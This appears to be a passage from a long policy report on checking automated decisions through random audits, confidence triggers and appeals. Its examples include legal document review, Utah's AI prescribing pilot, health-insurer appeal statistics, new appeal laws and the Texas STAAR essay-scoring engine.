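### Elusion tests in legal document search

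Companies in a lawsuit often have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks the documents, lawyers review those with high scores, and nobody reads the rest. To check what they missed, the lawyers can run an elusion test. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes the test as using a random sample of all documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. The share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate.

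Suppose a company has 100,000 documents. Lawyers review 10,000 and mark 8,000 as relevant. They then sample 1,500 of the other 90,000 and find 15 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 1%. This suggests that they missed about 900, so they found about 90% of the relevant documents (8,000 of 8,900), a share lawyers call recall. Recall corresponds to the share of errors that a benefits agency's trigger catches, and the elusion rate corresponds to the error rate among unflagged cases.

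A low elusion rate can be misleading when relevant documents are rare. If the lawyers had found only 600 relevant documents, the same 1% would still mean 900 missed ones, and recall would be 40%. An agency that reports a 1% error rate among unflagged cases should also report how many errors that rate implies and how many its reviewers found.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion test alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they rejected. In the first example, such a check might show that 1,000 of the 8,000 documents marked relevant were irrelevant, and that 600 of the 2,000 rejected documents were relevant. Recall would then be 7,000 out of 8,500, or 82%. The benefits agency has the same problem with its flagged cases. Some of its 200 corrections may have been mistaken, and its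 reviewers may have approved other wrong decisions.

### Utah's staged audit

A new system has no record of its performance on real cases, so an operator can start by reviewing everything and reduce the share as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year trial in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

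1. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
3. A physician reviews a sample each week.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, describes a stricter first stage, in which two physicians review each prescription. It says that in the third stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state.

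These conditions are sensible but weaker than they may appear. If physicians agree with the AI on 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from 89% to 98%. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170. This uncertainty matters less for acne creams than for heart drugs, and the company cites low risk as a reason for starting with acne.

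Agreement is also weaker evidence if the physicians see the AI's prescription first, because they may approve a treatment they would not have chosen. The test would be better if one of the two first-stage physicians prescribed from the same photographs and questionnaire without seeing the AI's choice. Some disagreement would be harmless, since several treatments can suit the same patient.

An earlier Utah trial, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, suggests comparing how often clinicians agree with the AI to how often they agree with each other. A State of Utah presentation reports that the two rates were the same. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the company itself analyzed the disagreements and that none rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state later added outside validation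 of the reported data. Its contract for the acne trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also lets the company give data to outside auditors whom the state has vetted.

In stage two, physicians still review every prescription, but a patient may have used the wrong cream before a physician notices. By stage three, most prescriptions get no review. If the AI issued 1,000 a month, a 10% sample would contain 100, and a month without errors would rule out only error rates above 3%. Six such months would lower the limit to 0.5%, if the company sampled at random and the software and mix of patients stayed the same. A sample of prescriptions would also leave out people for whom the AI prescribed nothing, so the audit should include them.

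### When an audit finds errors

An audit estimates how many errors there are, but it fixes only the ones in the sample. After finding 15 errors in 300 cases, the benefits agency can correct those 15 decisions, but about 435 wrong decisions remain among the 8,700 cases nobody has read.

From the stratified audit, the agency can tell which claims are worth reviewing. If a review costs $20, an error does $400 of harm, and reviewers are always right, reviewing all 900 claims from self-employed people would cost $18,000 and prevent about $72,000 of harm. Reviewing the other 8,100 would cost $162,000 and prevent about $65,000. The agency should therefore send future self-employed claims to officials and reopen those it has already decided. If most of the errors turn out to have a single cause, such as a misread tax form, engineers could fix the software and identify the affected claims directly.

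The smear regulations require a laboratory that finds cancer or a high-grade lesion to re-examine any negative smears from the same patient in the previous five years. This helps reveal how the laboratory missed the disease, and an amended report may still affect the patient's treatment.

Organizations don't always act on what they find. GAO reported that the IRS had not investigated why its examiners missed so much unpaid tax, and that the researchers who estimated the missed amounts did not share their findings with the divisions that do the audits. U.S. Bank stopped sampling transactions below its alert limits even though the samples had exposed the problem.

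An agency can commit to a response before it sees the audit results. For example, it might promise to lower the software's coverage unless it can be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged cases is below 3%. With 300 reviews, the software would pass only if reviewers found three errors or fewer. Software with a true error rate of 2% would fail this test about 85% of the time, but a larger sample would reduce these false alarms.

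The audit does little for individual claimants in the meantime. Someone with a wrong decision among the 9,000 unflagged cases has a one in 30 chance of being in the sample of 300.

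## Appeal by the people affected

A claimant can appeal a wrong decision even if it isn't in the audit sample. An appeal triggers a review independently of the software's confidence. Some researchers would make appeals the main way to bring people into an automated process.

### Humans only on appeal

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose that AI make the first decision in every case and that a person review only the cases someone appeals. Their model is the US federal court system, where a district court judge usually decides a case and the losing side can appeal to three judges of a circuit court. For AI decisions, the reviewers could be a team in the hospital or company that uses the AI, rather than a court.

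Their main argument is efficiency. If people appeal few decisions, a small number of specialists can cover a very large system. They also argue that appeals give people a voice and draw attention to facts that the designers left out. They add that having a person take part in every first decision can make the results worse, because human judges are less reliable than algorithms. But a reviewer could also make the results worse on appeal by overturning a correct decision.

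One of their medical examples is software that ranks patients for a donated kidney, partly by distance from the donor. Hawaii is so far from the mainland that an organ takes unusually long to arrive, and a human reviewer might decide that this justifies a different ranking. Psychologists call such a fact a broken-leg cue, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a professor will go to the movies when the professor has just broken a leg. Designers can't list every such fact in advance, but the person affected may know the one that matters in their case.

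In fertility care, software can rank embryos from microscope images. A young patient who can afford more treatment may accept the ranking, but an older patient who may not produce more eggs has more to lose if the software wrongly rejects an embryo, and may want an embryologist to look again. Neither can tell from the images whether the software is wrong, so an appeal adds no new facts, but it directs the embryologist's time to the patients for whom a mistake would matter most.

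Appeals seem less promising for the hospital readmission algorithm that Cohen and colleagues discuss. It used the cost of patients' care to estimate their need. Care for Black patients tended to cost less at the same level of need, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them. The problem may not be clear in any single case, so Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider many appeals together. But patients who never hear about an extra service have no reason to appeal.

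The comparison with courts is also weaker than it looks, because someone who loses in court has usually taken part in the case and received reasons. When software refuses a person a benefit, they may have had no chance to take part and received no reasons, so their appeal may be the first time anyone considers the case. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing ways of involving people.

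### What a claimant can add

A claimant may know a decisive fact that is missing from the form. For example, someone who was refused a benefit because of a partner's income can say in an appeal that the partner has since moved out.

Appeals can therefore be a very productive use of reviewers' time. The stratified audit estimated that 342 of the agency's 9,000 unflagged decisions were wrong. Suppose 200 of these cost the claimant money and 142 paid too much. If 20 of the 200 claimants appeal, along with 20 people whose decisions were right, reviewers will find errors in half of the appeals. They found errors in a fifth of flagged cases, and would find them in about 4% of unflagged cases drawn at random.

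But those appeals would correct only 20 of the 342 errors, or 6%. Even if all 200 underpaid claimants appealed and won, 42% of the errors would remain.

### Why most errors go unappealed

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about. A job applicant whom software ranks 400th may hear nothing. Many people who receive a decision don't know that they can challenge it. In a 2023 survey by KFF, a US health policy research organization, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take an insurer's denial to a government agency or independent medical expert.

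To appeal, people also have to see that the decision may be wrong. A claimant who receives $310 a month instead of $340 might need the agency's formula to notice the error. In the Massachusetts essay case, the teacher in Lowell could spot the faulty scores only by comparing them with the essays.

Then they have to decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble. Suppose it takes four hours, which the claimant values at $60 in total. Appealing a $400 mistake is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 15% (60/400). For a $100 mistake, the chance has to be above 60%, so many people with reasonable cases would not appeal. The threshold is higher for someone who can't take time off work or reads the agency's language poorly.

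The 142 overpaid claimants have little reason to appeal, though some may report the error for fear of having to repay the money later. When an error in one person's favor harms someone else, the person harmed may have no right to object. If one patient moves up the kidney list on appeal, another waits longer and will probably never learn why. When the Waymo car drove past the school bus in Austin, the children boarding it had no decision to appeal.

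### Appeals against US health insurers

US health insurers publish unusually detailed figures on appeals. The figures cover decisions by staff as well as software, so they are better evidence of how people use appeals than of how well AI decides. Insurers often require prior authorization, which means they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), private Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials.

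The newest figures, for 2025, are in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). They give the share of appeals that succeeded at the largest insurers, but insurers didn't have to report how many appeals they received. For bills that insurers refuse to pay after treatment, KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace:

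| Type of decision | Year | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2025 | not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorization | 2025 | not reported | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, prior authorization | 2025 | not reported | 43% |
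| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network bills after treatment | 2024 | about 0.3% | about a third |

The two Medicare Advantage rows are not directly comparable, because the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers.

In the last row, insurers denied about 85 million bills and received at least 262,982 appeals. Not all of those denials called for an appeal, since a quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate bill. But even after losing an appeal to the insurer, few people went on to an independent reviewer. At least 5,881 did, about 4% of those who could have, although some types of claim don't qualify.

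Medicare Advantage plans must automatically send every denial they uphold to an independent reviewer. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this gives the plans a reason to examine first appeals more carefully, which may help explain their higher overturn rate. If so, a high overturn rate partly reflects careful review.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

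Insurers overturned about 380,000 of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials, or 9%. The 80.7% figure covers only denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show that four in five of all denials were wrong. If the appeals all reached the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. The appeal records can't narrow this range.

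Two invented agencies show how this can happen. Each refuses 1,000 claims, receives 100 appeals and overturns 80 of them:

| Agency | Errors found on appeal | Errors among the 900 refusals nobody appealed | Error rate for all refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 18 | 9.8% |
| B | 80 | 720 | 80% |

At agency A, claimants understand the rules and mostly appeal when they are right. At agency B, people appeal if they have an adviser, which is unrelated to the strength of their case. The error rate among unappealed refusals could even exceed 80%, for instance if the software did worst on claims from recent immigrants, who rarely appealed.

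In 2024, Kaiser Foundation Health Plan had the lowest share of denials appealed, 1.6%, and also the lowest overturn rate, 51%. If overturn rates were high mainly because people with good cases are the ones who appeal, insurers with few appeals should tend to have high overturn rates. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its denials may differ from other insurers', but its figures are a reason not to assume that explanation.

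A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. The doctor may have left out a document and supplied it later. The 2024 figures also count an appeal as successful if the insurer reversed only part of its decision.

To estimate the error rate, an insurer would need to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed, and contact patients and doctors for missing facts. It has little incentive to do so, because at the 2024 appeal rate, 88.5% of its denials would stand even if it granted every appeal.

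### Legal rights in late 2026

In the EU, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention and to contest an automated decision, but only when the decision is based on a contract or consent. Most benefits agencies would rely on a law instead, so their claimants' rights would depend on the safeguards in that law.

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires similar safeguards for all significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and adds a duty to give people information about these decisions. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these provisions took effect on February 5, 2026, and don't cover earlier decisions.

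Police and other law enforcement bodies can withhold the safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about a decision would harm an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision themselves as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is sensible, because a suspect who doesn't know about a decision can't ask for a review.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after the platform removes a post or suspends an account. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, which can't be made by automated means alone. Meta's automatic rejection of the appeal about the Gaza hospital video would probably conflict with that rule. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, which gives some harmed third parties a way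 to appeal.

The United States has no general federal right to a human review of automated decisions. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will introduce a state right to one for decisions from January 1, 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or public benefits, even if a person makes the final choice. After an adverse outcome, the organization has 30 days to explain the technology's role and the person's rights. The person can then request a review by someone who has the training and authority to change the decision, looks at the primary evidence and does not default to the software's output.

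The right has large gaps. An organization has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a third party can't request one. The review requirement doesn't cover most health insurers and hospitals, or other insurers already subject to a separate state law on algorithms. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, also criticizes the exemptions and the lack of a right to sue.

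The attorney general still has to finalize the detailed rules before the law takes effect. Businesses have objected to the timetable. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the new obligations.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but apply only to businesses covered by its privacy law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A business can let people appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision, instead of letting them opt out of the technology.

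### Notice, reasons and cost

A letter that says only "your claim does not meet the criteria" gives a claimant nothing to check. If it says that the agency counted $900 a month from a second job, the claimant can reply that the job ended in March. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules, Kerry Thornhill argues that people need to be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong. An agency should also send the figures it used to people whose claims it approves, since some of them will have received too little. More detailed reasons will help some people learn what to hide, but most of the facts in such a letter are about the claimant's own circumstances.

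Cohen and colleagues suggest that an operator that receives too many appeals could charge a fee or penalize frivolous ones. In the earlier example, a $25 fee would raise the cost of an appeal from $60 to $85. The minimum chance of winning that makes an appeal worthwhile would rise from 15% to 21% for a $400 mistake, and from 60% to 85% for a $100 mistake. Refunding the fee to people who win, roughly as Texas does for test rescoring, would lower these minimums to 20% and 68%. Even a refundable fee mostly discourages people with small claims, whether or not they are right.

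If the people who don't appeal are the ones with good cases, Cohen and colleagues suggest offering free "appeal assistants", modeled on public defenders, or paying people who win. AI tools that draft appeals could also make appealing easier. But the efficiency argument depends on appeals being rare. If patients appealed half of Medicare Advantage denials, insurers would receive about 2 million appeals a year instead of 470,000.

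Cohen and colleagues' other way to limit the number of appeals is to let reviewers choose which ones to hear, as the US Supreme Court does. But a losing party in the federal courts has usually had one full appeal before reaching the Supreme Court. An agency that received thousands of appeals might also use software to pick out the promising ones, and a confident error could then survive without anyone reading the appeal.

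### Deadlines and suspension

Deadlines should apply to the operator as well as the appellant. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, reports that the August 2026 draft of Colorado's rules gave organizations 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to complete the review. A deadline for appellants should start when they receive the decision and its reasons, since an agency could otherwise use up the time by sending them late.

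Forty-five days is a long time for someone whose only income has stopped. One solution is to suspend the decision until the appeal is over. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ended their payments. But suspension gives even people who expect to lose a reason to appeal, and the agency may struggle to recover what it paid them in the meantime. Suspension can't help new applicants, who have no payments to continue, so they need a faster decision. A donated kidney remains usable for only a day or two, so a patient would have to challenge the ranking before a match came up.

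### A reviewer who starts afresh

Appeal courts decide some questions afresh, but on others they overturn the earlier decision only for a clear error. Cohen and colleagues would have people overturn an AI's decision only for a clear error where AI may be more accurate than people, such as in deciding whether a spot on an X-ray needs attention. They would have people decide questions of fairness afresh.

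Deferring to the software is risky even on questions of fact. Appeal judges defer to a trial judge partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses, but software that has read only a form has less information than a reviewer who has also heard from the claimant. The software's average accuracy is also a poor guide to its accuracy on appealed cases. The benefits software is right on about 96% of unflagged claims, but in the example it was wrong in half of the appeals.

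Colorado's August draft barred the original decision-maker and their subordinates from doing the review. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, it also barred the reviewer from using the automated tool. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* supports part of this approach. In its experiments on legal judgements, people who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment were more accurate when the AI was wrong. Comparing the reviewer's answer with the tool's afterwards would also help explain what went wrong.

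### Reopening similar cases

A successful appeal normally corrects one decision, but the software may have made the same mistake many times. Suppose 12 of the agency's 20 successful appeals involve a tax form that the software misread, and a search finds the same form in 150 other refusals. If the agency also reviews those claims, it can help people who never noticed the error or couldn't afford to object. In Massachusetts, a complaint about a few essays from one school led the contractor to rescore about 1,400 essays.

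Cohen and colleagues suggest sending appeals about the same software to a central team, which could notice patterns that a single case doesn't reveal. If many hospitals use the same system, the team could be an outside body that receives cases from all of them, though privacy law and fears of liability might hinder this.

The search may also find people who were overpaid because of the same fault. They didn't ask for a review, and a demand for repayment could do them serious harm. An agency that found the mistake through someone else's appeal could correct their future payments and let them keep any past overpayments.

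## Texas essay scoring: three triggers and an appeal in one system

The Texas state tests combine a self-assessment trigger, a check for unusual responses, a random audit and an appeal. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, has published how often its engine's scores matched human scores in spring 2024, both on randomly chosen responses and on those the engine scored with low confidence. Those two figures allow a rough estimate of what the self-assessment trigger missed, which isn't possible with Rhode Island's design.

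In spring 2024, students in grades 3 to 8 and two high school English courses wrote 9,690,388 responses on the reading and language arts tests of the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Each test had two short-answer questions and an essay. One short-answer question, worth 1 point, asked students to rewrite one or more sentences. The other, worth 2 points, was about a passage they had read. Readers gave each essay up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for conventions such as grammar. The reported score added the scores from two readings, so an essay could earn up to 10 points.

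### How a response reached a person

The engine scored every response, and the software then applied four rules in order:

1. A response that met certain conditions, such as an essay of eight words or fewer, got a zero without going to a person.
2. About 10% of the remaining responses went to people at random.
3. Responses with unusual wording or unusual scores went to expert raters.
4. Responses with a confidence score below the 10th percentile went to people.

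When a person scored a response, that score became the official one. People scored 28.2% of all responses, and the engine or the automatic zeros settled the rest:

| Reason a person scored the response | Short answers | Essays | All responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Unusual response | 1.6% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| All reasons | 27.8% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

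The 10th-percentile threshold flagged more than the expected 10% of responses in total because Texas used two versions of the engine. The first was trained on earlier tests. Engineers then retrained it on human scores from the first part of the random sample, and the new version rescored every response. Each version flagged about 10% of responses, but the two sets only partly overlapped.

Raters did not see the engine's score. One person read each short answer, a second person read a quarter of them, and an expert settled any difference. Two people read every essay, and an expert settled differences of more than a point.

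Two codes accounted for nearly all the responses that the final engine marked as unusual. The first is an independent trigger for responses that contain few words from the engine's training data. The engine gave this code to about 65,000 responses, and on every question, human scorers gave at least 97% of them a zero. The agency has considered no longer sending these responses to human scorers.

The second code covers essays that the engine's two component models marked more than a point apart, and very short essays that scored above the minimum. Experts gave about 70% of these 30,000 essays a score above zero for ideas. The experts' marks varied too much for any automatic rule to have replaced human review.

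### A model that predicts disagreement

A separate model produces the confidence score by predicting whether the engine's score will match the final human score. The model uses probit regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The inputs are patterns in the engine's outputs, such as how evenly the engine divides probability between two marks. As in Rhode Island, low-confidence responses are often on the border between two marks, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

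Engineers trained this model on responses from the random sample, so it could learn from errors the engine made with high confidence as well as from doubtful cases. But it uses only the engine's outputs, so it can't detect anything the engine's features miss.

The training sets were also small. Engineers used between 800 and 3,462 responses for each short-answer question, and only 376 for the grade 10 essay. They used the same responses to set the percentiles, so the threshold for that essay depended on the roughly 38 responses with the lowest scores. For short answers, the retraining data consisted mainly of responses on which two human raters had agreed, so the confidence model may have been trained on fewer disputed answers than it later ranked.

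For essays, the software puts the confidence scores for ideas and conventions on a common scale and adds them. If one score is well below average and the other is equally far above it, the total is average, and the software doesn't flag the essay despite the low confidence score.

### What the trigger missed

These are the average agreement rates for the 16 short-answer questions:

| Short answers | Engine and human agreed | Two humans agreed |
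| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Low confidence | 72.5% | 78.9% |

Low-confidence answers were harder for both people and the engine to score, but the engine's agreement with people fell much more than people's agreement with each other. On the random sample, the engine matched the human score slightly more often than a second person did. On low-confidence answers, it matched less often than a second person did, so it made sense to send these to people.

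The agency does not say what share of all disagreements the trigger caught, so the following is an unofficial estimate based on averages for each question. About 5.65 million short answers had no code and were not in the random sample. The software flagged 1.06 million of them, or 19%, for low confidence. If the random sample is representative, the engine and a human would have disagreed on 12.9% of the 5.65 million. The disagreement rate among flagged answers was 27.5%, so they contribute about 5 percentage points (19% × 27.5%), or two-fifths of all disagreements. The other three-fifths would be among unflagged answers, which no person read.

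Repeating the calculation for each question gives almost the same total, but shows a large difference between the two types of short answer:

| Type of short answer | Estimated disagreement, flagged | Estimated disagreement, unflagged | Share of disagreements caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting sentences (1 point) | 15% | 2% | 62% |
| Reading comprehension (2 points) | 39% | 17% | 37% |
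| Both | 28% | 9% | 41% |

The trigger caught roughly twice as many disagreements as flagging 19% of answers at random, which would have caught about 19% of them. It worked best on the sentence-rewriting questions, which had the fewest disagreements. On reading comprehension, a person would have given a different score to about one in six unflagged answers.

By this estimate, a person would have disagreed with the engine on about 430,000 unflagged short answers. Not all of these disagreements were engine errors. Two people disagreed on 15.2% of the random sample, and the same arithmetic suggests they would disagree on about 14% of unflagged answers, compared with 9% for a person and the engine. The comparison slightly favors the engine because its scores were compared with final human scores, some of which an expert had settled. About 29% of the random sample had also been available to retrain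 or test the engine, which may have further raised its agreement with human scores. Even so, many of the 430,000 answers were probably borderline.

For essays, differences of at least two of the six points for ideas are a more useful measure. The engine and the human readers differed by that much on about 10% of essays in the random sample and 18% of low-confidence essays. The trigger would have caught about 37% of these differences and missed roughly 160,000. A two-point gap can mean that both readers gave one point more than the engine's models did. The agency has no equivalent figure for how often two separate pairs of readers would differ by that much.

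Texas could replace these estimates with a direct count. It has a human score and a confidence score for each response in the random sample, so it could report how often the engine and the human disagreed on responses above and below the confidence threshold.

### Zeros that no person checked

The random audit excluded responses that got an automatic zero. A response got one if it was blank, was a refusal such as "I don't know", was mainly in Spanish, had too few words or was mostly repeated text. Essays also got one if they were mostly copied from the passage or question. About 320,000 essays, or 10%, got an automatic zero, compared with 1.8% of short answers. Roughly 150,000 of those essays were too short and 125,000 were mostly copied.

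The software assigned these zeros before it drew the random sample, and the sample's size suggests that it included none of them. In grade 3, 15.7% of essays got an automatic zero. The random sample contained 8.5% of all grade 3 essays, which is 10.1% of those without an automatic zero. If the software had drawn from every essay, the sample should have contained close to 10% of all grade 3 essays.

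Most of the automatic zeros are probably right, since an essay of eight words is unlikely to earn a point. The copying rule is riskier because it applies when 80% of a response exactly matches the passage, the question or the directions, so it could give a zero to a student who quotes at length and adds a few good sentences. People scored the responses with unfamiliar words, so the agency knows that a zero is nearly always correct for them, but it has no such evidence for copied essays. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen automatic zeros and found no mistakes, the agency could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was wrong. That would make the random sample only about 1% larger.

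The gap also affects the agency's fairness checks. The agency compared the engine with human raters separately for boys, girls, Black, Latino and White students, poorer students and English learners. Nearly every result was within its limits. The exception was one grade 10 reading question, on which the engine's agreement with human raters fell too far below the agreement between human raters for boys and for English learners. But these comparisons used the random sample, so they would not show whether the copying rule wrongly gave zeros to English learners more often than to others.

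The agency had described the procedure differently in a letter to districts, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024). According to the letter, responses with few words, repeated text, another language or copied material went to trained human scorers, so that they would be scored fairly. The letter covered the December 2023 tests, and the rules may have changed by April. But the agency later reported that it used spring 2023 data to choose the codes and decide which ones to send to people.

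Districts had asked about zeros because the number rose sharply that December. The agency told The Texas Tribune that most of the students were retaking the test after a low score, and that new scoring rules allowed a zero for a written answer that lacked structure or evidence. The agency let districts see how many of their students' essays were blank, had a code or contained text that scored zero. Districts could ask to read the essays in the last group, but not the others.

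### Rescoring on request

A parent or district that doubts a score can have a person rescore the response, but district testing staff must submit the request. The district pays $50 if the score does not improve, according to *Reporting Events*, the agency's online guidance. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that rescoring can't lower a score.

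The number of requests has grown quickly. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, gives the totals for reading tests in 2024 and 2026:

| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 2,758 | not reported | not reported |
| 2025 | about 21,600 | nearly 6,200 by late July | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 | 21% |

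The 2024 total may not count requests the way districts do, because Dallas alone reported sending more than 4,600 answers that year. The 2025 requests came from more than 3 million tests, and the agency was still reviewing some of them in late July.

Between 2025 and 2026, requests rose by about 43,000 and improvements by about 7,000, or one for every six extra requests, which suggests that districts had sent their strongest cases first. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the rise to superintendents hearing about the process from one another and from the media. The number of appeals is therefore weak evidence of whether the engine got better or worse.

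In 2025, Dallas sent 5,420 tests for rescoring, and 35% came back with higher scores. At $50 for each test whose score did not rise, the district would have paid about $176,000, or $93 for each improved score. At Thomas Jefferson High School, 22 of 59 scores rose, and seven students went from failing their English test to passing. One of them could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team, and another no longer had to give up an advanced course. Ben Jones, the principal, doubted that parents at the school, most of whom have low incomes, would have risked the $50 themselves.

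### How much the rescores prove

The agency told the superintendent of another district that writing scores naturally vary and that districts mostly appeal the ones likely to change. It added that the rescored responses included some first scored by people and some first scored by the engine.

In Texas's 2024 data, two people gave the same mark for ideas on only 64% of randomly chosen essays. If a new reader who disagreed was as likely to give a higher mark as a lower one, about 18% of essays would get a higher mark by chance. Because scores can't fall on appeal, the results would show only the increases. So the 28% success rate among tests that districts chose to appeal is weaker evidence against the engine than it first seems.

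But chance can't easily explain the grade 3 results. Dallas submitted about 450 of these tests in 2025, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points on the 10-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the grade 3 tests that districts submitted. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and human readers differed by two or more points for ideas on only 7% of grade 3 essays. Dallas chose which tests to send, so its results are weak evidence of how common such errors were, but increases of four points look more like a fault than ordinary variation. The published figures don't show how confident the engine was in these essays, or whether any of them were automatic zeros.

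A group of districts sued the state education commissioner, Mike Morath, in 2024, partly over computer scoring, but lost. In an opinion dated July 3, 2025, four weeks before the newspaper report on the grade 3 results, Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that the state's experts had supported automated scoring in great detail. One of them, Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests, attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement. Brister was not persuaded by the rescoring results either, reasoning that they could show whether the engine and a person agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'".

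That is correct for a single disputed mark, and it applies equally to the estimates for unflagged answers. It is less convincing for large changes that cluster in one grade. The state also treats the human score as official whenever it has both, so by its own rules, a student whom the engine scored lower than a person would have would have done better with a human reader.

The 2026 results give some support to the agency's claim that rescores are not specific to automation. Menchaca reports that people had first scored 42% of the responses behind the improved scores, and the engine 58%. People score only about a quarter of responses, so their scores were overrepresented among the corrections, perhaps because the trigger sends them the hardest responses. Determining whether human or engine scores were more likely to be wrong would require knowing how many rescore requests concerned each.

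The 58% amounts to about 7,700 scores. If half of the 160,000 larger essay differences estimated for 2024 disadvantaged the student, the engine scored about ten times as many essays too low that year as appeals corrected in 2026. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and measure slightly different things. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that scores changed for less than 0.5% of open-ended reading responses, but nobody had requested rescoring for most responses.

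### Changes since 2024

Agency spokesperson Jake Kobersky told Menchaca that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. In its 2024 report, the agency considered a smaller change, using only the retrained engine to flag responses. That would have sent fewer responses to human scorers, so the agency also considered raising the confidence threshold or enlarging the random sample to keep the share they score at 25%.

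The state has since added a trigger based on what is at stake for the student. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that a state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic human rescoring of certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year. The agency began early, with the December 2025 tests. If a student is one point below the next performance level, a person rescores the essay regardless of the engine's confidence. Families don't have to ask or pay. Districts receive a report with the original and new essay scores, according to *Additional STAAR Reports*.

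The new rule works well for small errors near a boundary, but it can miss larger ones. Suppose a student needs 30 points to pass and should have 31, but the engine gives 3 points to an essay that deserves 7. The recorded total is 27, which is too low for an automatic rescore, so someone at the school would have to notice the problem and appeal.

It is hard to tell whether the engine itself has improved. A July 2026 copy of the Texas Education Agency's list of reports includes studies of automated scoring for spring 2023 and spring 2024, but apparently none for spring 2025. Without a 2025 study, outsiders can't repeat the estimate for the tests that produced the grade 3 rescores.

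The largest correction of 2026 came from an annual expert review and did not involve the engine. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) describes how experts rechecked answers that consisted of a typed number, word or phrase. These were the shortest answers on the test, and few people would have picked them out as hard to score. About 27,200 students gained credit from the review, roughly twice as many as through all 64,489 rescoring requests. The changes raised the state ratings of nine schools and five districts.
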